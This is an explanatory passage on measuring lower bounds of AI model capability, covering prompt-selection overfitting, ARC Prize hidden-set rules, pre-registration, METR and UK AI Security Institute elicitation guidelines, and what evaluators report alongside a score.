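The inequality for the lower bound uses true success rates, but a tester has only estimates from a limited number of questions. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, whatever the prompt. Its measured score will still vary by about five points between prompts by chance. If the tester tries 100 prompts and reports the best score, that score will be about 62% on average, or about 54% if the test has 1,000 questions. On new questions, the winning prompt would score about 50%.

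More attempts per question would remove the luck, but the prompt might still work only on the questions used to find it. Testing the prompt on new questions guards against both problems.

The ARC Prize Foundation reports the best scores only for hidden tasks, to reduce overfitting and the risk that models have already seen the answers (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). For ARC-AGI-2, where the public and hidden tasks are about equally hard, its testing policy is to accept a new score from an outside submission only if the results on the two sets are within three percentage points of each other. For ARC-AGI-3, where the public games are harder, it allows a gap of 15 points. According to ARC Prize (2026), one contestant in the 2026 competition found that tests on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard scores.

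Testers can also fix the prompts and the scoring rule in advance, so that they can't later pick whichever ones gave the highest score. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol for pre-registering AI evaluations. In other sciences, pre-registration means publishing the plan for a study before collecting the results.

### What guidelines ask of testers

In its example guidelines for testing dangerous capabilities, METR tries to avoid both errors by treating failures differently according to their cause. Some failures are unrelated to ability, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions, a refusal on ethical grounds, or an answer in the wrong format. Testers should fix these even during the final test, or count the attempt as a success. Other failures have no obvious remedy, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical idea. Testers should try to reduce these on a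 separate set of practice tasks, but any that remain in the final test count as failures.

A third party can then read the records and check that the testers put each failure in the right category. If the model does much better on the practice tasks than on the final ones, the testers have probably tuned their methods too closely to the practice set. METR also asks testers to do at least basic fine-tuning and to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation with these guidelines when it wrote them, and it called them reasoned guesses.

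The UK government's testers follow a checklist described in the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. It includes a suitable baseline, a pilot study, and precautions against test answers leaking into the material that testers use to develop their methods. Under the checklist, researchers should try every prompting technique that might help, including chain of thought, and report the ones that didn't. Without those negative results, a reader can't tell how many prompts the researchers tried before reporting a low score.

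The AI Security Institute also considers who might use the model. Users differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. A prompt that only an expert chemist could write may reveal a real ability, but it is weak evidence of what a beginner could get from the same model. One model can therefore have several useful lower bounds, one for each kind of user.

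### What to report with a score

Evaluators should publish the whole prompt, including any system prompt and prefilled text, along with the settings and the software around the model. For ARC-AGI-3, the wording of the prompt alone would not explain the difference between 62.7% and 98.6%. Evaluators should also report how many prompts they tried and which questions they used to choose among them.

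Evaluators should describe the baseline in the same detail, because a badly chosen one can make almost any change look impressive, as the Qwen model with the looping problem shows. Where possible, they should report both the requested and the forced baseline, measured on the same questions with the same scoring rule.

The amount actually spent on a run is more useful than the planned spending limit. The ARC Prize Foundation's policy caps a run at $10,000, yet the GPT-6 Astra runs cost between $17,332 and $49,791. The number of tokens also matters, because prices change and a token limit can stop a model before it finishes.

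The report should also state how many attempts the model had at each question. A user who has to trust the first answer needs the single-attempt score, while the score for several attempts is useful to someone who can easily recognise a success, such as a programmer with a complete set of tests.

Testers might report a complete result like this hypothetical one. The model solved 62% of 500 new questions in one attempt and 74% in at least one of ten attempts, with up to 8,000 tokens per attempt. The testers had chosen the prompt from 40 candidates using a separate set of 200 questions. In one attempt, the model solved 55% when simply asked for the answer alone and 41% when the testers began the answer for it. Another team could then repeat the test with more attempts, more tokens or a better prompt, and see how far the lower bound on the model's capability rises.
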